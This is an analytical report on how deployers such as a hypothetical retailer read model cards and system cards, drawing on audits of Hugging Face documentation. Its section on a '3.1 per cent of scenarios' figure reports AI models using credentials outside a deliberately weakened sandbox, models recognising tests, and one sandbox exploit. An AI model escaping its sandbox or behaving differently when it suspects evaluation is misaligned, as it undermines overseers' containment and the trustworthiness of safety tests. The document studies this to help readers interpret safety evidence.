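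A vendor questionnaire, which a customer sends to a supplier before signing a contract, is closer still to the order for a seismometer. The retailer asks, "Do you test for prompt injection?" and someone in the developer's compliance team truthfully answers "yes" without knowing whether the model will recommend products or change delivery addresses. That's fine if the retailer's staff know why they asked and what to do with the answer. If they copied the questionnaire from a template, the answers may pass between the two organisations without anyone in either understanding what they imply for the help desk. A retailer that has never run a chatbot is also badly placed to list in advance all the ways one could mislead its customers.

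Suppose instead that the developer sends an engineer to the retailer. She is another deliverable if she only installs the system to a written specification, but she becomes an ambassador if she spends three months listening to the help desk and then tells her colleagues how retailers think. An ambassador mainly educates the group that sent her, so the developer would learn about refunds, while the retailer might learn much less about the model than it hoped. To learn more, the retailer could send one of its own staff to the developer, or hire the engineer, which would be referred expertise. In each case only one or two people have the understanding, and the organisation can lose it when they resign.

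Large customers may also divide a 200-page system card among their lawyers, security staff and product managers. Each reader could correctly approve a section while all of them miss a risk that arises from the combination of sections, unless someone can talk to the whole group.

The left-hand side of the table is more speculative. A profession of AI assurance, with its own training and recruits from both developers and deployers, would be an inter-language zone. A subversive zone would arise if one large developer's terms became standard only because so many customers had bought its models. Deployers would then use those terms fluently, which could look much like agreement to outsiders.

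A trading zone can change type. Rosbach reports a case study by Jenkins in which one did so when the participants' goals changed or the trade no longer met them. Such shifts can be abrupt, but the move to interactional expertise takes longer because people have to learn a language and get to know one another. A retailer that discovers after launch that the model card was not enough cannot acquire that understanding in a week.

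### Do the two sides have a contact language?

Developers and deployers share some terms, such as benchmark names, risk levels like "low" and the phrase "intended use". These appear in developers' documents, and a retailer deploying a model can repeat them in a contract. The terms are simplified, as speech for outsiders usually is. A benchmark score, for example, leaves out most of what the testers did.

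A simplified language can still support difficult work. Galison discusses a pair of physics textbooks from the 1960s by James Bjorken and Sidney Drell, who wrote one volume for experimenters and another for fellow theorists. The experimenters' book leaves out proofs. For example, it states that electrons obey the exclusion principle, which the theorists' book derives. But the experimenters' book also teaches readers to draw a diagram of a particle collision, turn the diagram into a formula by fixed rules, and calculate how likely the collision is. Some of these calculations are harder than the proofs in the other volume. Galison describes the experimenters' book as an attempt to create a stable pidgin.

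Most model documentation lacks the syntax that a contact language needs, meaning rules for combining terms to reach a result. Galison suggests that boundary objects are like a vocabulary list without syntax. The retailer can read that a model carries a "low" catastrophic risk, has a certain score for prompt injection and is suitable for customer service, but there is no shared rule for using these facts to decide whether the model may issue refunds. A rule such as "above this failure rate, keep the model away from customer accounts" would be a start. "Intended use" is the most promising of the three terms because it sometimes leads directly to an action, as when the makers of the comment classifier ruled out fully automated moderation. For now, the shared terms look more like a jargon than a pidgin, and Galison notes that some jargons never develop further.

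The claim that model cards provide a contact language would be weaker if deployers made the same decisions whichever risk level a card gave, or if developers and deployers acted on a term in incompatible ways and neither ever found out. Different understandings of "low risk" would not weaken the claim, because trading zones exist to let groups cooperate despite such differences.

Galison gives an example of a shared term that did expose an error. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists both calculated how many curves of a certain kind fit on a certain surface. Neither group could follow the other's methods. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Both knew that the numbers should match, and the mathematicians soon found a mistake in their computer program. Galison writes that this one number was, for a moment, the smallest imaginable trading zone,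 and a field of joint research grew from it. A benchmark name would work similarly if a retailer got much worse results than the model card reported and the developer accepted that the difference needed explaining. The name does little to connect their results if the developer can always reply that the retailer was measuring something else.

Another sign of a trading zone is that both sides contribute. On BioBike, an online computing platform for genome research, biologists and programmers extended the working vocabulary together, according to an abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications* list. A large AI developer and a shop are less equal, but that alone does not rule out a trading zone. Galison suspects that at the Radiation Laboratory the prestigious physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the ways of calculating. Similarly, developers might name the tests while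 deployers work out the rules for acting on them. If deployers contributed nothing, the arrangement would approach a limit that Galison recognises, where one side is so dominant that there is hardly any trade to study.

### Can a PDF take part?

In most of the successful cases, the groups worked in direct contact with each other, which a published document does not provide. The physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory worked alongside each other for nearly five years, at first in a single room. One physicist complained that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread", and wanted members of different groups to share a workplace instead. *Life in the Trading Zone* (2006), a study of an interactive marketing firm, likewise found that staff coordinated by making their work visible to each other and revising it as they went. Galison treats simplified talk without an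 engaged partner from another group as a limiting case of the trading zone. A system card is close to that case if nobody outside the developer discusses it with its writers.

Reading technical papers without talking to specialists can also lead to serious mistakes. Martin Weinel describes a case in another abstract on Cardiff University's list. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT, then stopped the public health service from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Most scientists accepted that the drug worked, but Mbeki presented the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to the debate. Weinel argues that knowledge drawn from the literature alone is not enough for technical decisions. A retailer's manager who reads a system card closely may likewise be able to quote a result but not to tell whether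 specialists would take it seriously.

Writing can help groups cooperate despite this objection. The electron theorists and experimenters traded largely by post, and Bjorken and Drell set out their pidgin in a textbook. But the correspondents could answer each other, and the textbook's readers already had years of training in physics. Closer contact doesn't always help, either. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied interpreters between Japanese and Brazilian steelmakers and found that the language barrier kept relations cordial because it stopped people with clashing beliefs from confronting each other. That helps when the clash is over manners, but a developer and a retailer who disagree about who should catch a false refund promise need to confront the disagreement before the help desk opens.

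## What studies of published model cards found

A section such as "intended use" can help a developer and a deployer cooperate only if the developer has filled it in. Several research teams have checked what published model cards contain, some by reading them and others by using software. Most of the cards they studied come from Hugging Face's Hub and describe open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The studies largely exclude the long system cards from companies such as Anthropic.

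### Which models have a card

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) collected every model card on the Hub as of 22 December 2025 and found that 753,881 of its 2,305,649 models, about a third, had none. Less than three weeks later, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the Hub's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* and found cards for 498 of them, or 99.6 per cent.

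The two figures are compatible because most models on the Hub have hardly any users. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, started with 2.9 million models and kept only 97,940 after requiring more than 100 downloads. Downloads were similarly concentrated in the October 2022 snapshot that Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed in *What's documented in AI?*. Only 43 per cent of models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A retailer that chooses a well-known model will almost certainly find a card, so the harder question is what the developer put in it.

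### Sections that developers left empty

Liang and colleagues had software search 32,111 cards for the usual sections, using keywords for each. This is how often it found them, in percentages:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

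Developers mostly described how they had made the model, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. The 2 per cent figure for environmental impact overstates how often developers wrote about it, since automated model-building tools generated about 85 per cent of those sections. When developers reported test results, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, although Mitchell and her colleagues had designed the model card to break results down by group. Only 8.1 per cent of the sections on uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

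Many model cards also have risk sections that developers never filled in. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, searched 461,181 cards collected from the Hub in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. It found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, but 52,983 of those had only the default template's request for details of the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, had any real information about risk, and much of that was copied. Removing cards with duplicate text left 2,672.

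Rao and colleagues also checked the October 2022 snapshot, where only 367 of the cards with risk sections lacked information about risk. Hugging Face released its new template that year, which may explain much of the change. A template supplies the heading before the developer writes anything, so it can increase the number of "risk sections" without giving deployers any new information.

The risk descriptions that developers did write vary a lot in usefulness. One card warns that its model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", which gives the retailer nothing to act on. Another mentions trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens, which an engineer can quickly test. Deliberate misuse made up only 4 per cent of the risks developers mentioned, but over 22 per cent of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. News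 reports are not a fair sample of AI failures, but a shop that handles refunds has good reason to worry about fraud.

Automated audits can make mistakes. Erfan and colleagues used a tool that turns each model's page into a machine-readable inventory. It found technical limitations for 16.7 per cent of their 97,940 models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 per cent, which is broadly in line with the other audits. It found no statements of intended use. People who read popular cards regularly find such statements, so the zero probably reflects how the tool extracts information. The same doubt applies to its finding that almost every inventory had a description but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

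### What a keyword count can and cannot show

Chae and colleagues report "safety-specific fields" in 376 (75.2 per cent) of the 500 models they studied. They seem to have reached this figure by searching for safety-related words, which they took from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards institute, and sorted into 12 categories. Information security came up in the documentation of 288 models; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256; and harmful bias in 183.

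It is unlikely that more than half of these cards really discuss weapons of mass destruction, because the word list for that category includes every word that begins with "capabilit", as well as "weapon" and "nuclear". "Capabilities" also counts towards information security, "synthetic" towards obscene and abusive content, and "environment" towards environmental impact. A harmless sentence such as "We improved the model's coding capabilities with synthetic data; set up a Python environment before you start" would therefore score in four risk categories. A warning the retailer needs, such as "Do not let the model approve refunds on its own", would score in none.

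A keyword count therefore cannot show that a developer has explained a risk or tested for it, because a broad disclaimer can score as well as a careful evaluation. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety passages often consist of such disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

The method is better at detecting cards that don't discuss safety. The list is so broad that a card containing none of its words very probably has no discussion of safety, and about a quarter of the most popular models seem to have cards like this. Word counts can also be used to compare developers, as long as the same false matches occur at similar rates in each developer's cards. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the words, while those for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained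 few. When the team used software to group the cards by their overall wording, several developers' cards again formed their own clusters.

Popularity, however, explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of these words. Qwen alone accounts for 19.2 per cent of the 500 models, and a company is likely to reuse its style of card. The 500 cards therefore represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions about what to disclose.

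### What people found when they read the cards

In April 2025, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 popular cards in full for *AI Model Cards* (2025). Fifty came from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and ten each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues. Intended use appeared in 69 cards, limitations in 38, bias in 23, risks and safety in 13 each, and privacy in 8. Five cards, all from Hugging Face, were nearly empty.

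Thirteen of 90 cards is about 14 per cent, far below 75 per cent. The samples differ, but a good part of the gap probably comes from the difference between reading for a topic and searching for a word. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which graded 100 Hugging Face cards by depth, found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics.

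In the 69 cards that state an intended use, Mehraj and colleagues noticed that these passages put more emphasis on how to use the model than on what to use it for. That helps an engineer who wants to get the model running, but a retail manager who wants to know whether it should talk to customers will not learn much.

To determine what a model card ought to contain, Puhlfürß and colleagues drew 25 papers at random from 83 suitable ones on responsible AI. They added the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI and three documentation frameworks, including the original model card and IBM's FactSheets. They derived 43 ethical requirements from these sources and checked ten cards against them. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

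All ten cards covered the quality of the training or evaluation and referred readers to further documentation. Nine stated an intended use. But the five praised cards between them met only 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones met 11. None of the ten explained how a user could get reasons for the model's output, how a person could override it, or what trade-offs the developers had made, such as giving up accuracy for privacy. Some cards warned of possible bias but gave no details of how the developers had looked for it or tried to reduce it. Four of the praised cards, but none of the trending ones, advised users on how to reduce risks. Only one card gave direct contact details for its developers, which a deployer could use to report a mistake.

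Ten cards are too few to support percentages for the whole Hub. However, the choice of cards should have favored the developers, so the gaps are hard to attribute to chance. A fairer criticism is that some requirements don't belong in a model card. One concerns how users learn that they are dealing with an AI, but for a help desk that depends on the retailer's chat window, which the model's developer has never seen. A "missing" item may therefore be a gap in the card or a job for the deployer, and the list of 43 requirements doesn't distinguish between the two.

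### Adding better cards to see what happens

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial, changing some of the cards. They selected 42 fairly new models from the Hub's 5,000 most downloaded, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, the team randomly chose 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

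The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that the biggest models would not swamp the rest. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect like this:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for models left alone)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as general growth in the Hub's traffic.

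In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for models with new cards and by 2.4 per cent for the others, so there was no sign of an effect. In the second, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent for models with new cards and did not change significantly for the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 29.0 per cent rise ran from 10.6 to 47.5, so the true rise could be modest or very large.

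Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The comparison models should also have accounted for much of any holiday slump. Only one batch of 16 models showed a clear rise, so the trial gives some reason to think that a fuller card attracts users, but no reliable estimate of how many. It also cannot show which information attracted them, because each new card added many kinds at once.

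### Do popular models have better cards?

The largest recent study of this question is *Learning From the Best* (2026), by Wu, Yang and colleagues. They began with 2.67 million models on the Hub on 28 February 2026 and excluded any that were less than six months old, were under 300 mebibytes or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10 per cent with the bottom 80 per cent on 31 features, ranking the models once by downloads and once by likes.

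Popular models had longer cards. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card length was 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one. When they were ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to code and research papers. The medians exaggerate the difference in length because the two groups overlap heavily. By the effect size measure Wu and colleagues use, a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

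*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones et al., 2024) had already reported a link between popularity and more complete cards among the 15,000 most popular models. In Liang's 2022 audit, the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Chae and colleagues, however, found almost no connection.

The studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted words, code examples and links, but not safety content. They note that these counts cannot be used to distinguish a long general card from one that explains the model's limitations. When they examined 18 popular cards more closely, they found that 12 had passages on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

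The studies also looked at different models. Wu's unpopular group includes models with two likes, while every model in Chae's sample is among the 500 most downloaded of more than two million. Documentation may differ mainly between obscure and well-known models, rather than between the 50th most popular model and the 400th.

That cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022, 39 per cent of the top 100 cards had a limitations section, compared with 22 per cent of the top 1,000, so popularity and documentation were still linked quite near the top. This may have changed as a few large developers came to fill the rankings with cards in their own house styles, or Chae's word list, with all its false matches, may be too crude to detect the link, but the published figures don't show which.

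Even where popularity and card length are correlated, the card may not be the cause. A large company has staff to write documentation, and its reputation attracts downloads whatever the card contains. A developer may also improve a card because a model has become popular and users keep asking questions. Wu and colleagues say that their results are not causal, whereas Jones and colleagues conclude that documentation quality "significantly influences model selection", which a correlation cannot establish.

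Some evidence supports the idea that the developer matters most. Wu and colleagues trained software to predict popularity from the cards' features. Its predictions worsened more when they trained it on one kind of contributor, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, than when they switched between types of task, such as language and vision. This fits Chae's finding that safety wording follows the developer.

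Liang's trial avoids the problem of telling cause from effect because the researchers chose which models got new cards. But those models had almost no documentation to begin with. Giving them 600 words could well bring in users, even if extra safety wording makes no difference to a model that is already famous. The trial is therefore compatible with Chae's result. For the retailer, a high download rank is a poor guide to whether a card will contain useful warnings, and the developer's other cards are probably a better guide.

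### Downloads are not readers

These teams studied what developers had written in model cards, and none watched a deployer use one. Their closest evidence about deployers was counts of downloads and likes. Wu and colleagues note that downloads include automated requests from scripts and applications, which can fetch a model without anyone opening its page. Even when a person visits the page before downloading a model, the count doesn't show whether they considered its limitations or just copied the code example.

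A useful model card can even reduce a model's download count. If the retailer understands a card's warning that a model tends to invent shop policies and chooses a different model, the card has served its purpose, but the developer has one download fewer.

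## How the same safety statement can be read in different ways

Even when a developer has filled in every section of the documentation, a deployer may take a sentence to mean something the developer never tested. Several statements from 2026 leave room for this. In the examples below, two invented employees of the retailer, an engineer and a compliance officer, read the same words. Their readings are based on what the words allow, and nobody has observed real readers making them.

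### 3.1 per cent of scenarios

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how the model behaves in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems) that the testers had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

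Suppose the retailer now uses AI agents that look up orders and issue refunds without waiting for staff, and that the agents do 10,000 runs a day. The compliance officer multiplies 10,000 by 3.1 per cent, expects 310 incidents a day and tries to stop the project. The engineer notices the words "deliberately weakened", decides that they don't describe the retailer's systems, and ignores the 3.1 per cent figure.

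The compliance officer's sum follows a reasonable habit. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want adopters to use the test results in a system card to analyse how likely a hazard is and how much harm it could do. But an estimate for the shop needs three numbers:

incidents per day = runs per day × share of runs with an opening × chance that the model uses the opening

An opening here is a credential or file that the agent can reach but should not use. The retailer knows how many runs its agents make each day. The test helps estimate only how often the model uses an opening, not how often one occurs, because the testers weakened the sandbox on purpose. If every run had an opening, and the model used it as often as in the test, the retailer should expect 310 incidents a day. If one in 1,000 runs had an opening, it should expect 0.31 a day, or about one every three days. If no run had one, it should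 expect none. The actual number could also exceed 310, since the model might use the shop's openings more often than it used those in the test.

The test does support a comparison between models, provided that Anthropic tested them under the same conditions. The drop from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent is too large to attribute to chance unless there were very few scenarios. But distinguishing 3.1 per cent from 3.3 per cent by the usual statistical standard would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model, so a customer should not choose between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the basis of this result.

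The engineer dismissed the figure too quickly. If a model sometimes uses credentials outside its sandbox, it may do so at the shop when somebody leaves the key to the payment system within reach. That is a reason to look for such keys, whichever model the shop buys. The figure is also for Mythos, while the shop would get Fable. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, so the tendency probably carries over, but the percentage may not.

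Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. At least one reader has already found a related figure puzzling. Anthropic scored transcripts from an automated audit from 1 to 10 for "evaluation awareness", and 43 per cent of those for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 requires signs that the awareness affected something the model chose to do. Awareness that made no difference scores 5 or less, so a reader who takes 43 per cent as the share of transcripts in which the model noticed the test may be underestimating it.

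The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the prevalence of evaluation awareness "surprisingly unclear" and blames confusing wording and incomplete results. The post's more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the 3.1 per cent figure for that effect without such an estimate.

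Deployers may also find figures for similar behaviour that use a different denominator. In its card for version 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). The same careless multiplication would give the retailer less than one incident a day if each run were a single completion, or up to 50 if each run took 50. Anthropic also describes a single case, which it rated as low severity, in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. An engineer who puts a share of scenarios, a share of completions and a single incident in the same spreadsheet column will get a meaningless trend.

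Some of the retailer's managers will see only the news coverage. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) mentions "controlled tests" in its summary line but not in its headline. Someone who reads only the headline could well think that Anthropic had been counting escapes in its customers' deployments.

### "Low" risk

In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases its overall judgment of catastrophic risk on claims with graded wording, such as that harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the second claim, though two of them on their own show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning is legitimate if the lines are independent. For example, if each cut the odds to a third, all four together would cut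 them to 1/81. But someone who quotes only one line of evidence will make the company sound much less confident than it is.

In a separate sub-claim about customers' use of the models, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from external usage is unlikely "compared with internal usage" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This sub-claim covers the retailer's help desk, but it still concerns whether the help desk could contribute to a catastrophe.

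The compliance officer's risk register has a box for the new help desk's overall level. She copies "low" into it from the developer's document. Under the shop's rules, staff don't have to approve what a low-risk system does. The engineer knows that "low" refers to the risk of catastrophe, but he doesn't change the entry because he assumes she knows this too.

Suppose the help desk has 10,000 conversations a day and wrongly promises a £30 refund in one of every 500. That makes 20 false promises a day. If the shop honours them, it loses £600 a day, or £219,000 a year. A model could cause these losses and still pose a low, or even very low, risk of catastrophe.

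Version 5.1 is more ready to assert falsehoods when instructed to in a system prompt, and this matters more to the shop. In the card's summary, Anthropic calls the model "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. Here the pressure would come from the retailer, which writes the system prompt. The compliance officer may instead picture an angry customer demanding a refund until the model gives in. Her reading would lead the shop to restrict what customers can type, when it should check its own instructions.

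Many safety verdicts compare a model with earlier ones as well as rating its risk. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A compliance officer can accurately quote the first half, and an engineer upgrading from an older Sonnet can accurately quote the second. The July card for Claude Opus 5 also relies on comparison. In it, Anthropic says that it had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties. A reader has to look up the Fable 5 card to find the basis for the verdict on Opus 5.

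On 25 June, 16 days after publishing that card, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in its summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body. The rating then rose to "low" in September, with version 5.1. A compliance officer who had copied the uncorrected summary would have "low" in the register for both versions and would miss the change.

Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate sections on its tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. These words grade what a model can do, and the card covers safeguards in a different section. A model with High biological capabilities could still pose a low risk of catastrophe if its safeguards are good. If the compliance officer's table has one column for "risk level", she may put Anthropic's "low" beside OpenAI's "High" and conclude that Anthropic is the safer supplier. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warned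 that the lack of a standard structure and format would confuse adopters who compare products.

Familiar words are more likely to mislead readers here than technical ones. OpenAI's card has a section called "Blocker Deception", and a lawyer who sees that title will know to ask what it means. She is less likely to ask about the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch page for customers. An engineer will read this as a boast about the quality of the model's work, but someone in compliance may take an industry standard to be a numbered document against which an auditor certifies a product. In Carlile's terms, "Blocker Deception" shows a difference of vocabulary and "industry standards" a difference of meaning.

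Readers who understand "low" as Anthropic does can still dispute it. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low, but objects to Anthropic's decision that the model does not trigger its threat model for automated AI research. He describes the judgements about small increases in risk as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions. He agrees with the outcome on biology, but wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have crossed the threshold. A longer definition of "low" might have been enough for the compliance officer, but it would not settle Mowshowitz's disagreement with Anthropic, which is about the evidence.

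She could also overstate how much outsiders have checked by writing in her file that "METR has reviewed the risk report." Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the section on misalignment, and they did not have the greater access to information that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators.

### A 59 per cent hallucination rate

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience and publishes two main results, accuracy and a "hallucination rate". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 per cent at its maximum effort setting. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists knowledge among the model's strengths, because only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test.

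The two results are consistent because the hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, it answers 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly and declines the other 164. The wrong answers are then 23.6 per cent of all the questions.

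The general rule is:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The same 59 per cent can therefore describe very different amounts of error:

| Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 354 | 246 | 35.4% |
| 60% | 600 | 236 | 164 | 23.6% |
| 80% | 800 | 118 | 82 | 11.8% |

The compliance officer will probably take "59 per cent hallucination rate" to mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false. The engineer may know the definition and correctly conclude that the model tends to guess when it should admit ignorance. A customer would want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one, and neither the 59 nor the 23.6 per cent quite measures that. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, it answers 836 and gets 236 of those wrong, or 28.2 per cent.

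A lower hallucination rate does not guarantee fewer wrong answers. A model with a rate of 30 per cent that got 200 questions right would give 240 wrong answers, slightly more than the 236 in the example. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If the next version got 700 right, 190 wrong and declined 110, its hallucination rate would rise to 63 per cent even though it gave 46 fewer wrong answers. A shop that automatically rejected every upgrade with a higher hallucination rate would reject this one.

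These percentages are a reason to find out whether the model guesses when the shop's policy pages don't contain the answer. They don't predict how it will perform at the help desk, because the shop's customers ask about parcels and warranties and the model may have those pages to consult.

### 55 per cent fewer blocks

Fable's classifiers are programs that check requests and block high-risk ones in cybersecurity and most biology research. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its own products, and considers the safeguards equally robust. An engineer who reads this may expect fewer interruptions to legitimate work, while a compliance officer may suspect that Anthropic has loosened the filter.

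We can't tell from the count alone who is right. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new version blocks 450 of the same requests. Those 450 might include all 100 dangerous requests, which would be a clear improvement because only harmless requests were unblocked, or they might include only 50 dangerous ones, which would not. Anthropic's assurance about robustness suggests the first case, but the evidence for it has to come from separate tests of the safeguards.

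"Block" is also misleading because when Fable blocks a request, a different model responds to the user, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An engineer who expects an error message may not realise that another model has answered. A compliance officer who approved Fable after studying its card may not have looked at the card for Opus 4.8.

### When a different reading does harm

Many of these differences don't matter, so a developer doesn't need to correct every customer's idea of misalignment. One way to identify those that do is to compare what the deployer would choose under each reading when making a particular decision. A difference is harmless for that decision if the choice stays the same, but it can do harm if the choice changes and the deployer acts on a reading that the evidence doesn't support.

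Suppose the shop's questions were like those in the test, with 600 out of 1,000 answered correctly. A wrong answer costs the shop £5 on average, and a refusal costs £1 because a member of staff has to take over. On the correct reading, the 59 per cent figure applies to the 400 questions not answered correctly, which gives 236 wrong answers and 164 refusals, at a total cost of £1,344. The compliance officer applies it to all 1,000 questions, which gives 590 wrong answers and a cost of £2,950 even before any refusals.

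If having staff answer everything would cost £2,000, the model is cheaper under the correct reading but more expensive under hers. If it would cost £4,000, the model is cheaper under both readings. The same misreading of the same sentence therefore loses the shop money only in the first case.

A statement is therefore not harmful or harmless in itself. The retailer could misread each of the four without consequence for one purpose and make a serious mistake for another:

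| Statement | Decision that either reading supports | Decision that depends on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 per cent of scenarios | Removing credentials that the agents don't need | Setting the number of staff who handle incidents |
| "Low" risk of catastrophe | Choosing between two models that both have the rating | Letting the model issue refunds without approval |
| 59 per cent hallucination rate | Using the model to sort emails into folders | Letting it answer factual questions unaided |
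| 55 per cent fewer blocks | Running a help desk that never gets such requests | Choosing a model for the shop's security team |

The wrong entry in the risk register does no damage if the payment system blocks any refund that a person hasn't approved. But the retailer will build that check only if somebody there thinks the model needs it, and staff may have concluded from the word "low" that it doesn't.

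### The developers' side

Developers can fairly reply that they state their conditions. Anthropic disclosed that the sandbox was weakened. One section of its August risk report covers the limitations of its argument about misalignment, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Another covers considerations outside the argument's scope. If a compliance officer copies only one word from the report, the company is hardly responsible for everything that follows.

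The documents also have several audiences. A regulator wants to know whether a release could contribute to a disaster. A researcher wants results that can be compared across versions, which is a good reason to keep reporting behaviour in a weakened sandbox. The retailer wants a failure rate for its own help desk, but no developer can provide one, because the share of runs with an opening depends on how the retailer sets up its systems. A general field rate from Anthropic would probably mislead more customers than the 3.1 per cent figure does. Explaining every term for every kind of reader would also lengthen documents that already run to hundreds of pages.

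This defence is stronger on what the caveats say than on where developers put them. The August report's summary of findings begins on page 9, the limitations of the misalignment argument on page 67 and the considerations outside its scope on page 69. Sidhpurwala and colleagues divide the contents of system cards into four categories: the system and its intended use, details of the model and data, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. They consider the last perhaps the most actionable for adopters. But a percentage belongs under evaluation results, and the sentence that prevents its misuse may belong under limitations, so the two can easily end up far apart.

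Developers sometimes find that their own wording was too broad. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later it revised two sections to make clear that they covered risks from failures like those it had already found in that model, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A compliance officer who read the first version on 8 April could reasonably have recorded that Anthropic had red-teamed the monitoring system, and she would learn of the correction only if she opened the document again.

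## Laboratory studies of people reading model documentation

Researchers have given model documentation to people and recorded what they did with it. Participants wrote to a manager, chose between two models, sketched a product feature, or talked through a model card as they read it. The better experiments can show that a document changed what its readers did. But because researchers hand participants the document and pay them to read it, these studies cannot show whether a busy deployer would have opened it.

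### Generated risk reports against ordinary model cards

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the 2,672 distinct risk sections they had found on Hugging Face's Hub to build a tool that drafts new ones. Given a description of a model, the tool looks up similar models' cards and similar cases among 649 in the AI Incident Database. A language model then adapts the risks from these sources to the new model, links them to example uses and suggests ways to reduce each one. The tool ranks risks higher if they have already caused harm in a recorded incident.

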